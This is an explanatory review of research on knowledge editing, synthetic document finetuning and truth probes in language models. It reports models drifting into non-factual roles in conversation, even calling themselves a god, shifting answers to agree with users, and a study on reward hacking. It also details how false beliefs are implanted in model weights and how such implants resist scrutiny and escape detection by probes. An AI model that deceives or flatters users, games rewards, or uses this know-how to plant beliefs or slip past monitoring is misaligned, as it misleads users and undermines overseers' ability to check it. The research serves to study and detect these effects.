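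The error term v* − Wk* is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, describes which directions the existing keys use most. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the update along those directions, which protects common keys better than rare ones. The denominator scales the update so that the edited key produces exactly v*. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one and can change the layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

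In a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The error is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. The update is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), so it changes each key's output by (−1, 1) times the key's first coordinate.

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
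|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), overlapping with it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit produces the intended output for the target key and doesn't change the output for the orthogonal key, but it does change the output for the overlapping key. In a real model, overlapping keys might belong to similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

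Meng and colleagues tested whether edits carried over to paraphrases and left facts about similar subjects unchanged. Their dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false facts. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also reached 100% on the original prompts, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

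The edits also affected free text. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Both details were made up, but they fit the new fact. The edit did not change the model's answer about the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. Changing one weight matrix altered answers across different contexts, so those answers depended on the weights.

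### Many edits to one model

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires an exact match on the new fact, whereas MEMIT only minimizes the squared error on all the new facts together. MEMIT can therefore use one formula for a whole batch.

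Large batches of edits are more likely to interfere with other facts. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang and colleagues try to prevent this by allowing only updates that don't change the outputs for the keys of facts they want to preserve. They collect these keys in a matrix K₀ and multiply each update Δ to the weights W by a projection P for which PK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

In the two-dimensional example, we could protect the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) this way. An exact edit would still send (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the orthogonal key, whose output ROME left unchanged, would give (0.75, 0.25). Protecting both keys would leave no direction for the update. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have much more room for such updates, but that room is still finite.

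*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main editing scores and then tested larger numbers of edits. Performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. But after only 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the score on similar subjects had already fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%, because AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sample of keys chosen for protection.

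Repeated editing can also change how a model uses its context. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) found that a series of edits upset the balance between relying on memory and relying on an external document, even for unedited facts. A good score on unrelated questions doesn't rule this out, because those questions come without a document.

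### Editing where tracing finds nothing

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one and then edited it at different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

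(p after the edit − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit achieved the largest possible increase.

Edits were not more successful in layers with stronger tracing effects, though they should have been if editing overwrote a fact where it was stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

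Much of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from edits failing at the last layer tested, since average rewrite scores were above 96% at every other layer. That also leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with scores for paraphrases and similar subjects, with another dataset and with GPT-2 XL.

A strong enough change to one layer's output can outweigh what the other layers add to the residual stream, so an edit can work in a layer that tracing did not pick out. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found the closest match between the two methods when they made editing resemble causal tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

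Causal tracing may still show where a model carries information about a fact. But a successful edit can't confirm that, because the edit would probably have worked in many other layers.

### How standard tests overstate success

The strength of the evidence from editing depends on how an edit's success is tested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied six editing methods to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. Such methods succeed about 96% of the time on standard tests, but when the edited model had to write its own answers, only 38.5% were correct on average. ROME's score on this model fell from 95.5% to 58.5%.

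Standard tests can overstate how well knowledge editing works, partly because of teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer. For example, a model asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married should answer "Horacio Coppola". Even if the model would have started with another first name, the test supplies "Horacio" and the model only has to produce "Coppola". Standard tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have added. Models edited with two of the newer methods often gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information.

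Comparing probabilities can also overstate how well an edit worked. The CounterFact benchmark counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one, even when the model would write neither. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counted an edit as successful only if the model wrote the new answer, and not the old one, within 50 tokens. After 1,000 edits with MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes, the success rate was 51.5% when comparing probabilities and 1.8% on the stricter test.

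An edited model can also produce the new answer for the wrong reason. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated versions of the questions, where the new answer should no longer fit, and concluded that most of the apparent success came from shortcuts. For example, an edit can change the weights so that "Paris" becomes likely whenever the Space Needle comes up, without storing a fact about the Space Needle's location.

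### When an edit misses its consequences

If the Space Needle were in Paris, a visitor would need euros, and Seattle would no longer have it as a landmark. Researchers call these changes ripple effects, and editing a single association in a model does not necessarily produce them. ROME and MEMIT edits don't carry over to the reverse of the same statement, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require separate edits.

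Some consequences of an edit are also hard to specify. For example, a one-sentence edit stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't determine whether the length of the year would differ or something else would compensate.

Training a model on a whole passage supplies more of this background, but the model may then learn to recall the fact only when the passage is in the prompt. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models edited this way often failed when asked a question on its own, but recovered when the researchers restored the text that had preceded the fact in training. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) adds that the training loss can be low even if the model hasn't learned the fact, because later parts of a passage become easy to predict from the earlier parts. These edited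 facts lie partway between stored knowledge and context, since they are in the weights but the model needs a particular prompt to recall them.

Thinking and conflicting evidence can also override an edit. *CRANE* (2026) studied reasoning models that also process images. The models sometimes rejected an edited fact in their thinking because it contradicted a picture in the prompt, even when the edit had gone into the weights correctly.

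*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts are also less likely to survive further training than facts learned in pretraining. It suggests that this is because an edit changes one or a few layers and often uses a single phrasing of the fact, whereas facts learned in pretraining appear in many different texts.

### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) imitates how a model learns facts in pretraining. Researchers generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the new fact were true, and train the model to predict them instead of calculating a change to one matrix.

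Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit on 24 false facts. They wanted to measure "belief depth", which they define as how far an implanted fact behaves like one from ordinary pretraining. They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Example of an implanted fact | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
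| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | A recent event that turned out differently |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, they started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. They then gave it to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three ways, one fact at a time:

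- Prompting: Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- AlphaEdit: they split the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the weights.
- SDF: they trained the model on 40,000 documents about the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each document averaged about 500 tokens, so the model saw the fact in roughly 20 million tokens of text.

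They also put a fixed tag before every synthetic document and excluded the tag from the training loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the SDF models tended to mention the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

### Use in tasks and under scrutiny

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks where the fact was relevant but the prompt didn't ask about it. One of their false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For this fact, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model then judged whether each answer was consistent with the true fact or the false one.

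Prompted models and SDF models both used most of the false facts in such tasks, though they used egregious ones less reliably. In one test, the false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked about courses for a finance degree, both models recommended psychology and cited the invented research behind the claim. The model edited with AlphaEdit didn't mention it.

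AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, even with more rewordings of each claim. It is poorly suited to the task because it links the vector at the end of a short subject to a short answer. When a claim needs a long clause to make sense, that vector contains much more than the subject.

When the researchers challenged the models, prompted models often went back to the true answer, while SDF models mostly kept the false one. In one test, the researchers told the model that someone had finetuned it on something false and to answer from first principles. In others, they asked the model to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns. SDF models sometimes tried to persuade Claude, using details from their training documents.

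Egregious facts were again the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted SDF's success well.

More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between accepting and rejecting the implanted fact during this reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

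The variety of the documents mattered more than their credibility. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions but much less well for indirect ones, which fits the idea that edits from a single expression stay shallow. Adding a notice to each document that its contents were false reduced the effect only for egregious facts. But when the researchers trained the model on chats that instructed it to pretend the fact was true, it stopped asserting the fact once they removed the instruction, apparently because it had learned to pretend when asked rather than learning the fact.

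SDF may also work less well for attitudes than for facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour after this training.

### What the implanted facts look like inside the model

A model could act on an implanted fact in every test and still represent it as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues used 200 general-knowledge questions to train linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, then applied the probes to the implanted facts. For both prompting and SDF, the probes usually classified the implanted false statement as true and the correct one as false, except for egregious facts.

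In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the SDF facts dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

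When a probe can tell an implanted fact from a true one, the model doesn't necessarily represent the implanted fact as false. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probes detected this difference.

### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

Prompting puts a fact in the context and SDF puts it in the weights, so comparing them helps show where an answer comes from. In ordinary tasks, the two sources produced similar behaviour. A user who reads a recipe for a cake baked at 450°F can't tell whether the model recalled the temperature or took it from its instructions. The difference appeared only under scrutiny, when the prompted model could return to 350°F because its weights still held that answer, as the competition hypothesis predicts. SDF changed the stored knowledge that the model would otherwise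 return to.

However, the challenge was not equally hard for the two models. When a prompted model is told it may have learned something false, it can disregard the suspicious claim in its prompt, but an SDF model has no such text to disregard. The prompted model also received far less evidence for the false fact, one system prompt compared with about 20 million tokens for the SDF model. Adding 20 example exchanges to the prompt, eight of them about the false fact, made the model more likely to assert it, but still less than SDF did. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the false fact's location.

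In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to treat facts in its prompt as its own knowledge. They placed a fact between special tags, followed it with documents that assumed it was true, and repeated this for thousands of facts. They then tested Qwen3-8B on facts that weren't in its training. A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

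The original model often followed the tagged fact but almost always cited its source. The citation was accurate, so the 9% measures how the model attributes the fact as much as how firmly it holds the fact. When users pushed back twice, the new training helped the model keep the fact, but SDF models still kept theirs more often. How firmly a model holds to a fact in its context therefore depends partly on training.

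Sutradhar and Roger also used a refined version of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the models' middle layers. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact from its prompt. They were much weaker when an SDF model processed its own implanted fact, or when the newly trained model processed a fact in the tags.

The result for the original model seems to conflict with the probes of Slocum and colleagues, which classified most prompted facts as true. The two experiments used different models and measures. They also used different prompts: one used the most convincing of 20 long prompts, and the other used a short statement. A persuasive prompt may change how a model represents a claim more than a short statement does. Nobody has yet run both measures on the same prompts.

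Whether SDF erases the old fact or only outweighs it is also an open question. Qwen3-32B could still produce 350°F as common advice, so at least some of the old information survived. Minder and colleagues' knob for choosing between context and memory could help test this, since it works in Llama 3.1 8B, a model in which Slocum and colleagues also implanted facts. If the prompt gave a third temperature and the knob were set to favor memory, an answer of 450°F would show that the model now recalls the implanted fact as stored knowledge, while 350°F would show that it can still recall the original.

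## What truth probes measure as a conversation goes on

When a model goes along with a false claim in its context, its internal vectors may still distinguish the claim from the truth. Researchers look for this with truth probes, which are linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. A probe's classification of the same claim can reverse within a few turns of conversation. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so a probe whose classification reverses can't be measuring only stored knowledge.

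### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers collect labelled statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false). They run each one through the model and record the residual stream vector h at one layer and position, often the full stop. The probe turns this vector into a probability:

p(true) = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

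The vector θ is the "truth direction", and the number b shifts the threshold. The sum θ·h + b is the probe's logit. A logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. Logistic regression chooses θ and b to minimize the average of −log p(true) over the true statements and −log(1 − p(true)) over the false ones.

A simpler method sets θ to the mean vector of the true statements minus the mean vector of the false ones. Farahani and colleagues' arbitration vector is also a difference between two means.

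Testing on new statements of the same type isn't enough, because θ may have picked up any feature that correlates with truth in the training set. In a list of cities and countries, for example, the true statements pair names that often appear together. Researchers therefore also test probes on other topics and on negated sentences. They often report the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

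### Searching for truth without labels

Probes trained on labelled data require someone who knows the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS trains a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. For each yes-or-no question, the program writes one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and records the model's vector for each.
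2. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there.
3. It trains a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes outputs near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. But 0.2 and 0.9 also give 0.05, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate when they scored the probe.

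Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. This suggests that knowledge can survive a misleading context, but Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered examples had a similar effect, so the wrong answers may have lowered accuracy because they made the prompt unusual, not because they were false. CCS was also robust only on vectors from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the prompt. On vectors from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

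### Truth or something that goes with it

Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such probes may not measure truth at all. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) summarize the objection in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Empirically, the probes failed on negated sentences, even when the training data included negations. Conceptually, many properties of a sentence are as consistent under negation as truth is, including whether most people believe it and whether a person mentioned in the text would believe it. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an arbitrary probe can match the loss of any CCS probe.

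In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with simpler data and harder tests on the LLaMA-2 models, training probes on one kind of statement and testing them on others. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, presumably because it cancels features such as the close association between "Paris" and "France", which is present whether or not the sentence contains "not".

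They also checked whether the probes merely detected probable text. In negated statements about cities, probability and truth have a correlation of −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such data, so the truth probes must have detected something other than probability.

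To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ to its vectors for false statements and asked it to label them true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mean-difference direction trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 on this test and 0.97 on the reverse test, which tried to make true statements look false. The direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same tests, though it classified truth poorly, so a direction can change a model's labels without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark think the direction for likely text had this effect because truth and probability were closely correlated in the test statements.

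The problem with negation now appears to depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but generalized well in the middle layers. The conceptual objection is harder to answer. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial facts and concede that they can't distinguish truth from common belief.

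### Hidden knowledge

If a probe finds the right answer when the model's output is wrong, the model may hold knowledge that it doesn't express. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with model outputs in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On GPT-J, probes were more accurate than the model's answers by 0.7 percentage points on general yes-or-no questions, 4.5 points on science questions and 20.6 points on a set of factual claims.

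Some researchers had described such gaps between probe and output as deception. Liu and colleagues found few cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. The exception was the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. More often, one of the two had low confidence. The comparison also favours the probe, which is trained on thousands of labelled answers while the model gets none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output was more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets.

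Two later studies, both from 2025, made a stronger case. Gekhman and colleagues reported that hidden states contain factual knowledge missing from the output. Orgad and colleagues argued that models "know more than they show", though their probes transferred poorly between tasks. The gap that Calderon and colleagues found between encoded and recalled facts is a behavioural counterpart to these findings.

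Recent tests show much smaller gaps on ordinary questions. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction for correct answers in each of 12 models. They tested the models on three knowledge benchmarks. The direction was less accurate than the model's best multiple-choice output in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. In 34 of the 36, though, it was more accurate than an output method that compares the probabilities of the answers' full wording. How much knowledge seems hidden therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for the answer.

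*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about 3 points at most, which was within the noise. It argues that a model has to represent its decision to refuse a question, whereas correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), however, found that adding hidden states to a predictor that already used the output raised its AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model.

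TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was the exception in Armstrong and colleagues' results. On this test, the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B. Hidden knowledge seems to matter most when the familiar continuation is false, which is also when recall and text prediction are most likely to differ.

### Why text prediction could create a truth direction

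Nobody labels statements as true or false during pretraining, so it isn't obvious why a model should have a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one emerges because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that recognizes one false statement can predict the next statement better.

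The toy corpus consists of short texts with two subjects and two attributes, such as "Poland Warsaw France Paris". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. After "Poland Warsaw France", the model should confidently predict Paris. After "Poland London France", it should spread its prediction over all the cities.

The benefit of tracking truth follows from the loss. Suppose the model has memorized every capital and there are a great many cities. In a true text, a model that has worked out that the text is true gives Paris a probability of 1, while a model that ignores this gives it ρ, at an extra cost of −log ρ. In a false text, ignoring it costs an extra −log(1 − ρ). On average, the cost is

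H = −ρ·log ρ − (1 − ρ)·log(1 − ρ)

This benefit is 1 bit per text when half the texts are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are, which may explain why separation took longer to appear in the experiments when more of the texts were true.

In a one-layer model, the truth signal comes from comparing a stored fact with the text. The attention head adds the stored capital of Poland to the residual stream and subtracts the city in the text. If both are Warsaw, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector. The model then rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges the rest of a short vector, including the prediction of Paris. If the city in the text is London, nothing cancels and the prediction stays flat. After the rescaling, a linear probe can separate true texts from false ones.

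When 99% of the texts were true, the model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 training batches, but the linear separation appeared only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues also saw memorization come before linear separation when they trained small transformers with MLP layers on paired sentences from CounterFact.

The evidence from natural text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of events were labeled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so they are only indirect evidence that false claims cluster.

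The pretrained Llama-3-8B behaved as the account predicts. In statements about which language someone speaks, the correct language was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the layer 11 truth direction made the correct language more probable, even after false sentences.

This account weakens the contrast between truth and consistency. The model needs stored knowledge to detect that London doesn't go with Poland, but training rewards this only because it helps predict how the text will continue. After unreliable text, the truth direction makes the model less likely to give the right answer next, which keeps it consistent with that text. In the toy corpus, the "true" attribute is only the one that appears most often with a subject, so the account can't separate truth from common belief either. Ravfogel and colleagues present this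 account as one way a truth direction could arise, and expect real models to use others as well.

The output of truth probes on real models changes with the preceding sentences. Schouten and colleagues gave models of 7 and 13 billion parameters a premise, such as that four children are playing in water, followed by a hypothesis, such as that the children are wet. The premise generally changed the probe's output for the hypothesis, as it should, but premises that should have made no difference often changed it too. Moving the premise's vector along the truth direction also changed the output for the hypothesis, which suggests that the model uses this direction when it draws conclusions from its context.

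### Gemma on opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tracked truth probes in Gemma 3 27B from one turn to the next.

The researchers wrote two kinds of yes-or-no questions. General questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, have answers that shouldn't depend on the conversation. Topic questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), concern what the conversation is about. The factual answer was "yes" for half of the questions in each set. The researchers added each question to the conversation, followed it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's vector at the answer. They trained the probe only on general questions.

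Their margin score adds up how far the probe separates the two answers to each question:

margin = sum over questions of [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

Here φ is the probe's logit. If "No" to the question about sound scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the factual answer to a later question scores −1 and the non-factual answer scores 2, that question adds −3. If the direction no longer separated factual from non-factual answers, the margin would be near zero. A clearly negative margin means that the probe still separates them but tends to score the non-factual answers higher. A shift that changes both answers' scores equally cancels out.

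The first test was a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model then answers two questions wrongly, in one case placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin on general questions became negative, so this probe may have learned which answer the model is supposed to give rather than which is factual. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, keeping the factual labels. The new probe, which they used for the main experiments, had to find a direction that stayed the same when the instruction reversed the answers.

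### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, from published research, is about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

In both cases, the margin on general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin on topic questions became negative. The effect appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could separate factual answers reliably, and continued through the later layers. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

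| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

These percentages are the accuracy of the model's answers, not of the probe. Guessing, or always saying "yes", would have scored about 50% on the balanced chakra questions. Gemma scored 0%, so it gave the non-factual answer every time, however the question was phrased, because it was following the position it had taken in the conversation.

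The consciousness result is harder to interpret because the labelled answers depend on whether a language model has experiences, which is disputed. The fall to 36.4% therefore shows a change of position, but not necessarily a loss of accuracy. The chakra questions are better evidence because their answers are less disputed.

The stability on general questions is partly a result of how the researchers chose the layer for each probe. They based the choice on the probe's accuracy on general questions in several prompts, including the conversations they were about to test. However, they found the same ranking of question types in the other layers, so this choice doesn't explain the difference between general and topic questions.

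### Replayed conversations, live conversations and stories

The margin on topic questions reversed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies. This suggests that the replayed script didn't have its effect just because the words weren't Gemma's own.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user tells the model it is being evaluated and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions then moved much of the way back. The margin on general questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

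Stories had much less effect than conversations. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the sun, its margin on questions about the story's claims hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed the margin somewhat more, but far less than the conversation did. This comparison helps separate agreement with statements in the prompt from fit with a role, which are two senses of in-context consistency. Both stories contained many false statements, but neither put the model in the role of someone who believed them. However, the stories and conversations also made different claims, so the role may not fully explain the difference in effect.

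The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion one showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of its context. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test it further. CCS was less stable than the labelled probe. Many of the CCS runs that had classified general questions with at least 90% accuracy fell below chance on the same kind of question after a long conversation.

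### When steering reverses

The researchers also steered Gemma with a direction taken from the position just before the answer. Without a prior conversation, this steering made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, it made "no" more likely on chakra questions, but it still made "yes" more likely on the consciousness questions throughout. A developer who tests a steering vector in one long conversation therefore can't assume that it will work in another.

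Because this direction comes from a different position, the experiment doesn't show that the probe's own direction affects answers. Lampinen and colleagues list this among their limitations. They measured factuality after the answer was in the text, so they can't easily test what it causes, and asking the question may have changed the role the model was playing. They tested few conversations and concepts, and they don't know what mechanism changes the vectors.

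### Belief, role play or a faulty probe

Gemma's stored knowledge stayed the same, which counts against saying that it changed its beliefs. "Belief" could also mean the model's current position, but that position reversed whenever the speaker in the argument changed, and one critical exchange undid much of the shift on chakras. People don't usually change their beliefs this easily, although they can easily change what they are arguing for.

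Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the change as role play, an account that their co-author Murray Shanahan developed with others in 2023. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by many kinds of speaker, including ones with opposite beliefs. Post-training makes a helpful assistant the default, but the model can still play the others, and a conversation is evidence about which one it should play. This explains why replayed and live conversations had similar effects, why the stories had little effect, and why verdicts on the model's identity worsened most after the conversation in which it became a god. It also explains why the verdicts on chakras reversed while those on general facts did not. The co-occurrence account can't explain this because its toy model has one truth value for a whole text.

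The remaining possibility is that the probe never tracked truth. Training on opposite day rules out only one alternative, a direction that follows an instruction to reverse answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on three models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They checked whether each probe still marked as false the claims that the model rejects in its default role. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers followed the same description of the character.

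von Klinski and colleagues then separated truth from three things that usually go with it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt states that "Nora" privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The wrong answer follows a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets, and the right answer breaks it.

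Every earlier probe failed at least one of these three tests. A new linear probe, trained on a combination of elementary facts and answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three and also separated true from false answers best when the models played characters. The hidden states therefore still contained information about what the default assistant would accept, but the earlier probes did not detect it.

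*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures by proposing that a model has many truth directions, some general and some specific to a subject. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's data, but were close to chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data together worked well in both cases. However, a direction that is good for detection may not be the one the model uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the most general direction made correct answers slightly less likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along most of the specific directions made them more likely.

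Role play and a faulty probe are compatible explanations. Gemma may have taken on a role, and the probe may have measured what counts as true for the speaker in that role, a kind of confusion that Levinstein and Herrmann described. Von Klinski and colleagues also used Gemma 3 27B as one of the three models in their experiments, so their probe could be run on the chakras conversation. If its outputs stayed the same while the model's answers reversed, the earlier probe was at fault. If its outputs reversed too, that would suggest that a long conversation changes the model more than a one-line character description does.

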